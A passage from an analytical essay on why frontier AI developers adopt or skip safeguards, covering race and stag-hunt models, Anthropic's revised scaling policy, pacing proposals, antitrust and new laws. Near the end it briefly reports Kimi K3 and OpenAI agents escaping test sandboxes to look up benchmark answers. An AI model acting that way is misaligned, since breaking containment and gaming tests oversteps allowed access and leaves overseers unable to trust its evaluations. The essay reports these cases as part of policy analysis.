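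The effect of liability also depends on the developer's own estimate of the danger. If managers in the first example believed that the chance of disaster was only 0.2%, and that the safeguard would cut it to 0.05%, the safeguard would pay for itself only if they were liable for $200 billion, twice the total loss. Managers who want to release a model have an incentive to believe the lower figure. A developer who is indifferent to disaster and expects not to pay for it has no reason, under this calculation, to adopt the safeguard.

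### Racing to the precipice

So far this section has treated the developer as deciding alone, but much of what a developer loses by delaying comes from having rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and *μ*. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

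A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. Here *e* measures enmity, from 0 if the team doesn't mind who wins to 1 if it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster. When *μ* is large, capability differs widely between teams, so a team gains little by skimping on safeguards.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can still win by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*. Its AI would then work with a probability of about *s* − *Δ*, so that is its expected payoff from racing. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability *s* and the follower gets *s*(1 − *e*). Racing pays only if

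*s* − *Δ* > *s*(1 − *e*), which means *s* > *Δ*/*e*

The leader can therefore be as safe as *Δ*/*e*, up to the maximum of 1, without tempting the follower to race. It has no reason to be less safe, because it is already winning and would only make a disaster more likely. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4. The follower would get 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 by racing and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by staying behind, so it gains nothing by racing. Armstrong and colleagues give the same rule.

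The race ends with a 60% chance of disaster, even though both teams would rather have avoided one. This is the best outcome the race offers. If the race starts from full safety, safety stops falling at 0.4, but if the follower had already cut its safety to zero, the leader could not set its own above 0.2 without losing.

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all teams choose the same safety level *s*. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more than losing. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. These two effects balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), again capped at 1. When each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), so weaker teams take more risk.

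Their formulas imply the following chances of disaster at an enmity of 0.5.

| What teams know | 2 teams, *μ* = 1 | 5 teams, *μ* = 1 | 2 teams, *μ* = 4 | 5 teams, *μ* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and with five teams the winner is seldom weak. The danger always rises with enmity between teams and falls as capability matters more (a higher *μ*).

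Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that ignorance is never more dangerous than knowledge in this model. Their table shows that at *μ* = 1, teams that know everyone's capability are safer than teams that know only their own, contrary to the abstract's claim that danger rises with everything teams learn about one another. The order reverses at *μ* = 4, because a leader who can see its rivals' capability cuts safety whenever the runner-up is close, and close races are fairly common. This is a mild argument against publishing exactly how far ahead each developer is, but not against publishing how good their safeguards are, since the model has no uncertainty about safety.

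These results depend heavily on the assumptions, especially that safety does nothing except slow a team down. A commenter in the online discussion *ai arms race* objected that teams may need some safety to make an AI that works in the real world. Every team would then provide that much safety for selfish reasons, and the race would reduce only the safety beyond it. If each unit of safety slowed a team half as much, the follower would have to cut twice as much safety to close the same gap, and the leader's safety in the example would double from 0.4 to 0.8. Engineers who make a filter cheap enough to run on every request therefore also reduce the pressure to cut safety.

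The model understates the risk because it leaves out harm from the teams that lose, and a developer in second or fifth place can also sell a dangerous system. If five developers each released a system with safety of 0.9, the chance of at least one disaster would be 41%. The model also assumes a single race with a single prize, whereas real developers release new systems every few months and can recover from losing a round.

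### The race to the top

Amodei believes that competition can also push developers to adopt safeguards. In a "race to the top", a company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and market forces then lead others to copy it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) bases this mainly on hiring. When recruits join because of a good practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei says that once a few candidates have done so, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. By the fifth time, a rival "gets really sick of it", as quoted in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026). Amodei reports that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

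A safeguard could plausibly pay for itself by helping a developer attract or keep staff, because skilled researchers are scarce. In the invented example, the safeguard's benefits fell $225 million a year short of its cost. At Anthropic's average revenue per employee, 34 people would bring in that much. If each brought in only a tenth of the average, the safeguard would have to attract or keep about 340 people, which is still conceivable for a company of several thousand.

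Some practices have spread. Obsolete notes that other leading developers published their own scaling policies after Anthropic published the first in 2023. OpenAI also followed Anthropic in admitting embedded evaluators. Neither case proves that recruits were the cause. By the time OpenAI admitted evaluators, the Hugging Face break-in had put both companies under public pressure, and OpenAI had its own reasons to respond.

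The copies also tend to be weaker than the original. Mowshowitz, in *AI #195*, describes OpenAI's evaluators as only "somewhat embedded", and Anthropic has loosened the scaling policy that others copied. We would expect this if companies compete on what recruits can see, because a candidate can easily find out whether a company has a safety policy but not whether its monitors work.

Amodei's other evidence is a list of nine decisions that lost Anthropic money or reduced its lead. It includes the Mythos delay, the biology filters, the clash with the Pentagon, support for California's AI safety law and a refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control. Amodei wrote it in October in reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had listed nine complaints. Calvin objected to about $500 billion of computing deals, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and the company's retreat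 from promises to slow down or stop on its own. Other complaints concerned a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state AI laws, and a letter to Congress saying the summer's break-ins were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration.

Amodei called the first few items ordinary business, defended the policy changes as necessary flexibility, and agreed that the company could have handled the letter and the bill better. thezvi accepts that the nine decisions were costly, but thinks other considerations compelled Anthropic to make several of them.

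Both lists can be accurate, because a company can make sacrifices for safeguards while helping to speed up the race. Amodei admits this tension. The race to the top works best for the company in front, but staying in front accelerates the whole field. The argument also requires that rivals followed Anthropic, and the list of its sacrifices doesn't show that. On biology filters, some rivals did the opposite and advertised the difference. Holding Mythos back fits both theories, because the leader in the race model also gives up part of its lead for safety.

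People inside the companies have been less satisfied. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who stayed, thinks there is a more than 10% chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade. To someone who accepts that estimate, 6% of research computing looks like far too little to use on safety.

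A resignation is better evidence than a complaint from outside, because the person has seen the company's work and gives up a well-paid job. It still doesn't show how much computing power safety research needs. If the research is short of people or good ideas more than chips, as it may be, doubling its share of computing power would achieve little. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* states that the company's figures would probably shift if developers coordinated on a slower pace. This suggests that competition influences how Anthropic uses its computing power, which is roughly what the critics allege.

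Anthropic's filing warns that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less constrained competitors. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow frontier AI development on its own and that it plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Anthropic's seven founders keep 50.1% of the votes, so they can choose to accept lower profits without investors simply overruling them. But the company has promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing, and owes most of it regardless of how much customers use Claude.

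The race to the top probably works for practices that are visible and take little money or time, but there is little evidence so far that it makes rivals accept months of delay.

### What a slow takeoff changes

In a slow takeoff, small disasters are likely to come before large ones. This makes liability work better, because a company can pay for the early losses, and those losses give managers evidence against an optimistic estimate of the risk. Insurers and customers can also learn which developers have more accidents. But lawsuits often take years, and if the takeoff lasts only a year or two, courts may still be hearing the case over the first accident when it ends. As models grow more capable, the possible damage also grows past what any company could pay.

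A long takeoff makes losing one round less damaging. If second place still earns billions, a developer has less to fear from a rival's success, which is like lower enmity in the race model. But a long takeoff also gives more companies time to catch up, which shrinks the leads that leave room for caution. In the model, the average lead is a third of *μ* with two teams and a sixth with five. Yeni Şafak cites an Epoch AI estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. At that pace, a developer that needed six months to build a safeguard for a new capability would see the capability become available to everyone before it had finished.

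A slow takeoff gives customers longer to notice which models are reliable, but it also gives competition longer to push prices down. Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September, and the Chinese company Moonshot sells its best model at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. A developer with thin margins will find it harder to pay for vetting, monitoring and review, especially if customers don't see the benefit.

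Recruits lose influence as AI takes over research, because AI agents can't choose a more responsible employer. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, nearly six for every employee. Amodei's mechanism is therefore strongest now, while companies still compete for people, and will probably weaken as the models become more dangerous.

The last stretch before superintelligence would bring back the conditions of the race model, even if progress until then had been gradual. Once a developer believes that the first company to automate its own research will leave the rest behind, second place is worth little and a month's delay could destroy its business. Anthropic already tells investors something close to this in a filing, which Mowshowitz reads to mean that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve recursive self-improvement.

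## Agreements and laws that bind competing developers

A developer that fears falling behind may still adopt an expensive safeguard if it can count on its rivals to adopt it too. Suppose two developers each decide whether to adopt one without knowing what the other will do. If both adopt it, the danger falls and neither loses customers, so each gets a payoff of 4. If neither does, each gets 2. A developer that adopts it alone bears the cost and loses business, so it gets 1 and its rival gets 3.

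| Developer's choice | Payoff if the rival adopts | Payoff if the rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt | 4 | 1 |
| Do not adopt | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the chance that the rival adopts. The average payoffs are

adopting: 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*

not adopting: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

so adopting pays when *p* is above one half. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who need each other to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. Both developers want the same outcome and hold back only because they doubt each other. An agreement can be enough here, even without penalties, as long as each believes the other will keep it.

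Now suppose that the lone holdout gets 5 instead of 3. Not adopting is then worth 2 + 3*p*, which is always 1 more than adopting, so each developer does better by not adopting, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both developers would still prefer both adopting, which gives them 4 each, to neither adopting, which gives them 2 each. A promise to adopt doesn't help, because each gains by breaking it, but a penalty of more than 1 for not adopting would make adopting the better choice.

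If the holdout payoff is *T*, a developer does better by adopting only if *p*, the probability that its rival adopts, is above 1/(5 − *T*). When *T* is 3.5, the developer needs to be more than two-thirds sure of its rival, and when *T* is 4 or more, no level of confidence is enough. *T* may well rise during a takeoff, as second place becomes worth less, so developers could make an agreement in good faith and find a year later that keeping it is no longer in their interest. Trust is also harder with more rivals. If a single holdout spoils the result and a developer has five rivals who decide independently, each must be 87% likely to adopt for there to be an even chance that all five do.

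### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its first scaling policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to adopt safeguards whatever its rivals did. If it couldn't put suitable protections in place before its models reached the next danger level, it would pause development and release. But in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the promise always had an exception. At first this covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version of the policy, Anthropic widened it to any case where another developer had passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic could then lower its own protections, and would press the US government to regulate. The exception was in a footnote, and many people thought the pledge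 was unconditional.

Version 3, in February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic's main reason was the collective action problem that also led it to stop promising level 4 security. It gave three other reasons: politics in Washington had turned against regulation, one company probably could not build some of the strongest protections alone, and its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. A laboratory trial might have settled the matter, but such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they end. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but evidence this uncertain persuades few people.

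Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) concedes that the situation the company fears, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones carry on, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic gave up the pledge because it expected rivals not to match it, though that expectation had not been tested. The expectation was reasonable, but acting on it could help make it come true. Williams and Freund worry that some of the companies that modelled their policies on Anthropic's will treat the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

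They find more merit in Anthropic's argument about honesty. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could trigger very expensive protections or even a pause, so the company had a motive not to declare it. By the rough estimate above, a month's delay now costs Anthropic about $650 million, and a borderline reading of a few tests could decide whether it bears that cost. Dropping the pause weakens the motive but doesn't remove it, because crossing a threshold still brings extra duties and bad publicity.

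Anthropic still promises to keep its ASL-3 protections whatever others do. Beyond that, it has three commitments that depend on competitors:

1. It will follow its own recommendations for the whole industry when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing so.
2. It will adopt stronger protections if it has a clear lead.
3. If it has strong evidence that a competitor's protections work better, it will make a significant effort to match them, provided the cost is comparable.

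The first commitment makes sense in a stag hunt, but only if some developer moves first. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic used to start with a high level of protection and lower it if rivals fell short, whereas it now starts with a lower level and raises it if rivals raise theirs. If every developer followed the old rule, all of them would start with strong protections and have no reason to lower them, but under the new rule they could all wait indefinitely for one another. The second commitment fits the race model, in which a leader can be more cautious the larger its lead, but Anthropic decides for itself whether its lead is clear. The third needs no agreement. It works for a better filter but much less well for a long delay, because how much a developer loses by delaying depends on who else is delaying.

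Williams and Freund initially disliked the update but later came to view it more favorably. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and fallen behind, or kept it and used the exception, which would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They prefer a company that admits it won't pause to one that promises a pause and finds a way out, and they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They also value the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of nonbinding goals that came with the new version. But they think a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and that a report that finds the risk unacceptable but justifies a release will attract less attention. They think Anthropic could easily have promised more, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases its most capable models. They also argue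 that if the obstacle is a collective action problem, the company should campaign harder for laws.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have clauses about rivals too. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had actually changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall danger. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind is vaguer in its 2025 framework, saying only that its adoption of its protocols may depend on whether similar organisations adopt similar ones. OpenAI's version is better because rivals can respond to a public announcement, and because the company promises to remain more careful than the least careful developer.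 But each of the three companies judges for itself whether the condition for relaxing its safeguards has been met, and each would save money by relaxing them.

### Proposals to slow down together

A developer can't respond to its rivals' safeguards if it doesn't know what they are. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published at the end of November, OpenAI complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories work to comparable standards. It had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI was in the position of a player in a stag hunt, who does best by cooperating, but only if the others cooperate too.

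In July 2026, 1,171 people at frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The statement was easy to sign because it commits nobody to slow down. But John Schulman of Thinking Machines, another signatory, valued it for helping to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. This matters in a stag hunt, where each side has to know that the other is willing to cooperate.

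On 12 September Amodei went further and proposed a three-step plan. Companies would first admit embedded evaluators. Frontier companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. He had seen little point in a slowdown in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

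The replies were friendly but had little substance. Sam Altman agreed with the aim and accepted the evaluators. Elon Musk's whole first answer was "Dario is right," according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Musk later added that research itself was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold new capabilities back from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding capabilities back would reduce misuse but do little about the acceleration that worries Amodei, which comes from models that companies use internally. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not endorse the plan, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. He argued that laboratories already have a strong incentive to correct their models because consumers will not buy a dangerous product.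 But the people harmed by a dangerous model are often not its customers. President Trump rejected a slowdown, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

By 30 November Amodei was asking for legislation, with five elements. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists them:

- Companies would have to assess risks when they start to train a new frontier model and when they start to use it internally, as well as before release, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
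- A government body, or outsiders it has approved, would test models and audit companies. The authorities could block training, internal use or release if the risk to society was unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators would get access close to an employee's.
- After a large gain in capability, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next generation, and the regulator could extend the wait.
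- The authorities could stop a model that reached a given level of capability without the safety and security standards to match.

The wait is the most original of these. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes Amodei comparing it to a control rod in a reactor. It slows a company down less than it may seem to, because the older model keeps working during it. If the new model does research 20% faster than its predecessor, the predecessor does in 90 days what the new one would have done in 75, so the company loses 15 days. If the new model is twice as fast, the company loses 45. The wait therefore slows a company more when each generation improves more on the last, which is when a takeoff most needs slowing. If each model helps to build the next, a 90-day wait would also limit a company to about four generations a year.

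Anthropic is testing a 14-day version of such a rule, during which it will use a new model only for safety and security research. If the model would speed up the company's work by 20%, this amounts to a delay of a little over two days. The trial will show whether the rule is workable, but the sacrifice is small. The company made a larger one by moving the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, and it will delay further if its security and alignment work is not good enough by then.

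The wait would be hard to enforce. Outsiders can't see what a company does with an unreleased model, and a company could split one large improvement into several small ones, none of which triggers the rule. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports the assessments and audits but similarly doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that would be hard for Meta or xAI, Musk's AI company, to game.

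OpenAI's proposal, published the same day, resembles Amodei's fifth element. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI would define these thresholds mainly by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and would make the first depend on how well people can monitor the model. A single number would leave less room for the kind of rewording that Anthropic's research threshold underwent. However, companies would first have to agree on which text to use. Perplexity also mostly reflects the first stage of training, so it could miss abilities that a model gains later from reinforcement learning. OpenAI has made a useful first move in a stag hunt by publishing its own figures over time, although they are commercially sensitive.

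### The antitrust obstacle

An agreement among competitors to improve their products more slowly looks a lot like a cartel. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat a pacing deal as a restriction of output or innovation. Existing exemptions for joint research only partly cover such deals. According to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026), Amodei had asked for an antitrust waiver so that rival laboratories could discuss joint limits. Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for a waiver.

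Within a week, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, describes a complaint made up almost entirely of the executives' public statements. The plaintiffs don't dispute that the executives' fears are genuine. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence of intent. They want an injunction and triple damages. Whatever its merits, the case gives executives a reason to talk less openly about coordination, which makes it harder for each company to judge what the others will do.

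Officials are unsympathetic to an antitrust exemption but open to cooperation on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate safety work and offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. A possible model for new guidance is a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies about sharing technical information on cyberattacks. Laboratories could probably exchange jailbreaks, incident reports and defensive techniques on that basis, but the statement does not settle whether they may coordinate release dates or the pace of development. New guidance would not stop private lawsuits either, because it binds only the agencies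 that issue it. The government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

Lawyers disagree about how serious the antitrust problem is. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run and so helps competition. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies made trouble for themselves by talking about slowing down, when they could have agreed on safety protocols and let slower releases follow. Clubic also cites a European counterexample, in which carmakers that had worked together on cleaning exhaust gases agreed not to do better than the law required and paid about $1 billion in fines. Developers should therefore write any common standard as a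 minimum that each is free to exceed. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still included a debate over whether current law was clear enough.

Some critics think the safety argument is a pretext. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse, and The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects that only rich incumbents could afford the rules Amodei wants. Incumbents would gain from a ban on catching up. But the objection is much weaker against a requirement to secure model weights or screen for weapons, particularly if the requirement applies only to the largest companies or the most dangerous models.

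The more an agreement needs enforcement, the more antitrust law gets in the way. In a stag hunt, developers can achieve a good deal by sharing information and publishing what they do, which is mostly legal. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would have to punish anyone who went too fast, and rivals who privately punish one another for competing come close to the textbook definition of a cartel. Only a government can safely impose such penalties. It can also reach developers who refuse to join, which is why Amodei considers regulation the most effective way to pace frontier development.

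### The White House Accord

The US government chose a voluntary agreement instead. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* sets out its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that they don't break into systems unintentionally.
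2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outsider assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of it and receives the reports.

The list is sensible, and it responds to the summer's break-ins. A company that followed it in spirit would be less likely to leave a warning with people who couldn't act on it. But the accord has no penalties, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or method of testing. Two companies could both comply even if one had a much weaker filter. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which might fill this gap. The accord includes no commitment to slow down. People from Microsoft and Amazon, which both build AI models, attended the meeting but did not sign.

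Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei described it as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility. Which view is right depends on why developers might break the accord. If they mainly doubt one another, a public promise, with outside auditors who would notice a breach, could make each more confident in the others. If each would gain by cheating even when the others comply, executives have to value their moral obligation more than the business they give up by complying.

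Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes the same point about outside evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, and Karpf replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up. An evaluator without such backing can still embarrass a company, which hurts a business that sells itself on safety much more than one that doesn't.

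### What the law requires

Several governments have turned parts of the companies' voluntary policies into law, as Anthropic hoped they would when it published the first such policy. The main US state laws apply to large frontier developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) summarise them.

| Rule | Applies from | Main duties |
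|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar to the other two, with a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| The EU's AI Act | August 2025 for general-purpose models | Assess and reduce serious risks from the most capable models |

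The EU's code of practice explains how to meet the duties in the last row. Signing it is voluntary, but developers who don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

These laws mostly require a developer to disclose what it does about danger, and let it decide how much to do. Disclosure is still useful because published frameworks and prompt incident reports help each company learn about the others, and OpenAI complains that it lacks this kind of information. Illinois's audits should make the published claims more reliable, but the first is more than a year away, a long time in a fast takeoff.

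The state fines are small relative to developers' revenue. The RAISE Act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and its maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of that threshold. At its third-quarter rate of sales, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. California's maximum is also $1 million per violation. In the previous section's invented example, a company could save $300 million by skipping a safeguard. If the regulator had an even chance of catching it, the fine would have to exceed $600 million to deter it.

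A small fine can be enough to enforce a small duty, such as publishing a document or sending a report on time, because complying costs a company very little. A small fine can also change a close decision. In the stag hunt, a penalty of half a point for not adopting reduces how confident a developer must be that its rival will adopt, from 50% to 25%. But no state fine comes close to the value of a month's head start.

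Another weakness of SB 53 is that it also penalises a company for breaking its own published framework. This makes the framework enforceable, but it gives the company's lawyers a reason to promise little. Anthropic has written a Frontier Compliance Framework for the law, separate from its scaling policy. thezvi sees this as a sign that companies will prepare one document for the regulator and another that they actually use.

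European fines can be much larger. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. For a company with sales of $5.6 billion a month all year, 3% would be about $2 billion, roughly what three months' delay would cost Anthropic. The Act uses the previous year's turnover, so a company that is growing very fast would pay much less relative to its current size. A fine this large could change a decision about a safeguard if the Commission were willing to impose it and could prove the breach.

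### Federal control over releases

The strongest sanction in the US so far came from export controls, not an AI safety law. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would see top models up to 30 days before release, but disclaimed any licensing requirement. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's two most advanced models off the market in the dispute over the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had found, and OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare concludes that the US has a licensing system in practice.

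Losing a model costs a developer far more than a fine. If the withdrawn models had brought in a tenth of Anthropic's later monthly revenue, their 19 days off the market would have cost about $350 million. That is enough to make a developer take safeguards seriously, but a penalty improves safeguards only if companies know how to avoid it. The Amazon jailbreak was minor by Anthropic's own tests, and The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that in early November officials were still declining to explain how the system works. A developer that doesn't know how to avoid the penalty may put its effort into good relations with the administration instead of a better filter.

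Three proposals in Congress would give this power a clearer legal basis. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests, and let the government block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
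| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for harm that their models unintentionally do to third parties, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

All three would provide the penalty needed in a prisoner's dilemma, because a developer that skipped its safeguards could lose the right to sell its model. The MONITOR Act focuses on the release of models, so it leaves a gap if the main danger comes from models that companies use for their own research. The SAFE AI Act does the most to close that gap and is the closest to Amodei's proposals, although Amodei would make companies liable only if they had failed to take reasonable care.

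None of these is law yet. Democrats take control of Congress in January, which improves the prospects, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer so far, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would begin in mid-2028, while the AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human researchers before the end of 2027.

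## Developers who do not share the aim of safety

Agreements and laws help most with developers that would like to be careful but fear falling behind their rivals. Some developers see no point in a safeguard even if every rival has one, and others work where US and European law does not reach. The measures that would change these developers' behaviour depend on what they want.

### Five kinds of developer

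Each developer in this table would adopt some safeguards purely for its own benefit.

| Developer | Safeguards it wants anyway | Safeguards it has little reason to pay for |
|---|---|---|
| A firm that wants profit and is indifferent to harm to outsiders | Obedience, protection of customers' data, security for weights it earns money from | Filters that protect strangers |
| A firm that thinks the risk is small | The same, and cheap precautions against bad publicity | Anything that costs months or much revenue |
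| A firm that values open release above control | Obedience, and good behaviour trained into the weights | Account checks, monitoring, protection against theft |
| A state seeking an advantage | Obedience, secrecy, strong protection against theft, filters that protect its own territory | Limits on use against other states |
| A group that wants to do harm | Obedience and secrecy | Every limit on misuse |

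Real developers usually belong in more than one row. Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, sells access for profit, publishes its weights, and operates under a government with its own aims.

All five want a model that does what they tell it. A company can't sell an agent that wrecks its customers' databases, an army doesn't want a weapon that picks its own targets, and even a terrorist needs a model to follow orders. They therefore all have some reason to restrict a model's permissions and monitor what it does without being forced to, and they may work hard at this even if they don't care what happens to strangers.

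Self-interest still leaves some risks unaddressed. A developer loses little when its model damages someone else's property. In August, Kimi K3 escaped a test sandbox to look up a benchmark's answers online, much as OpenAI's agents had done in July. A firm indifferent to safety would mind this mainly because it spoils the test. A firm that doesn't believe models can deceive it will look for mistakes but not for deception. A state that thinks a rival's success would be nearly as bad as a disaster (high enmity, in the race model) may accept a large risk of losing control of its AI if caution would mean losing the race.

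Misuse is different because the victims are usually strangers, so the developer pays for a filter and others get most of the benefit. The main exception is a developer that expects to be among the victims. In October China proposed to ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and to restrict exports of AI tools that find software vulnerabilities. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the draft cites the danger to critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems. A state has good reason to keep such tools from people who might use them against it, but an export rule still leaves its own agencies free to use them against others.

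### What the companies do

Moonshot shows how far a developer of open-weight models will go voluntarily. Before it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training text and reinforcement learning exercises, but kept general programming. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the company's own results on a test of exploiting real software flaws. The earlier Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, the released K3.1 Pro solved 81%, and a version of K3.1 Pro trained with that material solved 90.5%.

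The cuts therefore doubled the share of tasks the model failed, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Moonshot aims not to release weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This commitment depends on competitors, because the ceiling rises each time a rival releases a model that is better at hacking. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, so an attacker who finds K3.1 Pro too limited can download a slightly better model.

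Moonshot publishes its weights so that more organisations can inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. This is a serious reason, because a hospital outside the US couldn't get the first version of Mythos 5.1 at any price, but it can run Kimi if it has the hardware.

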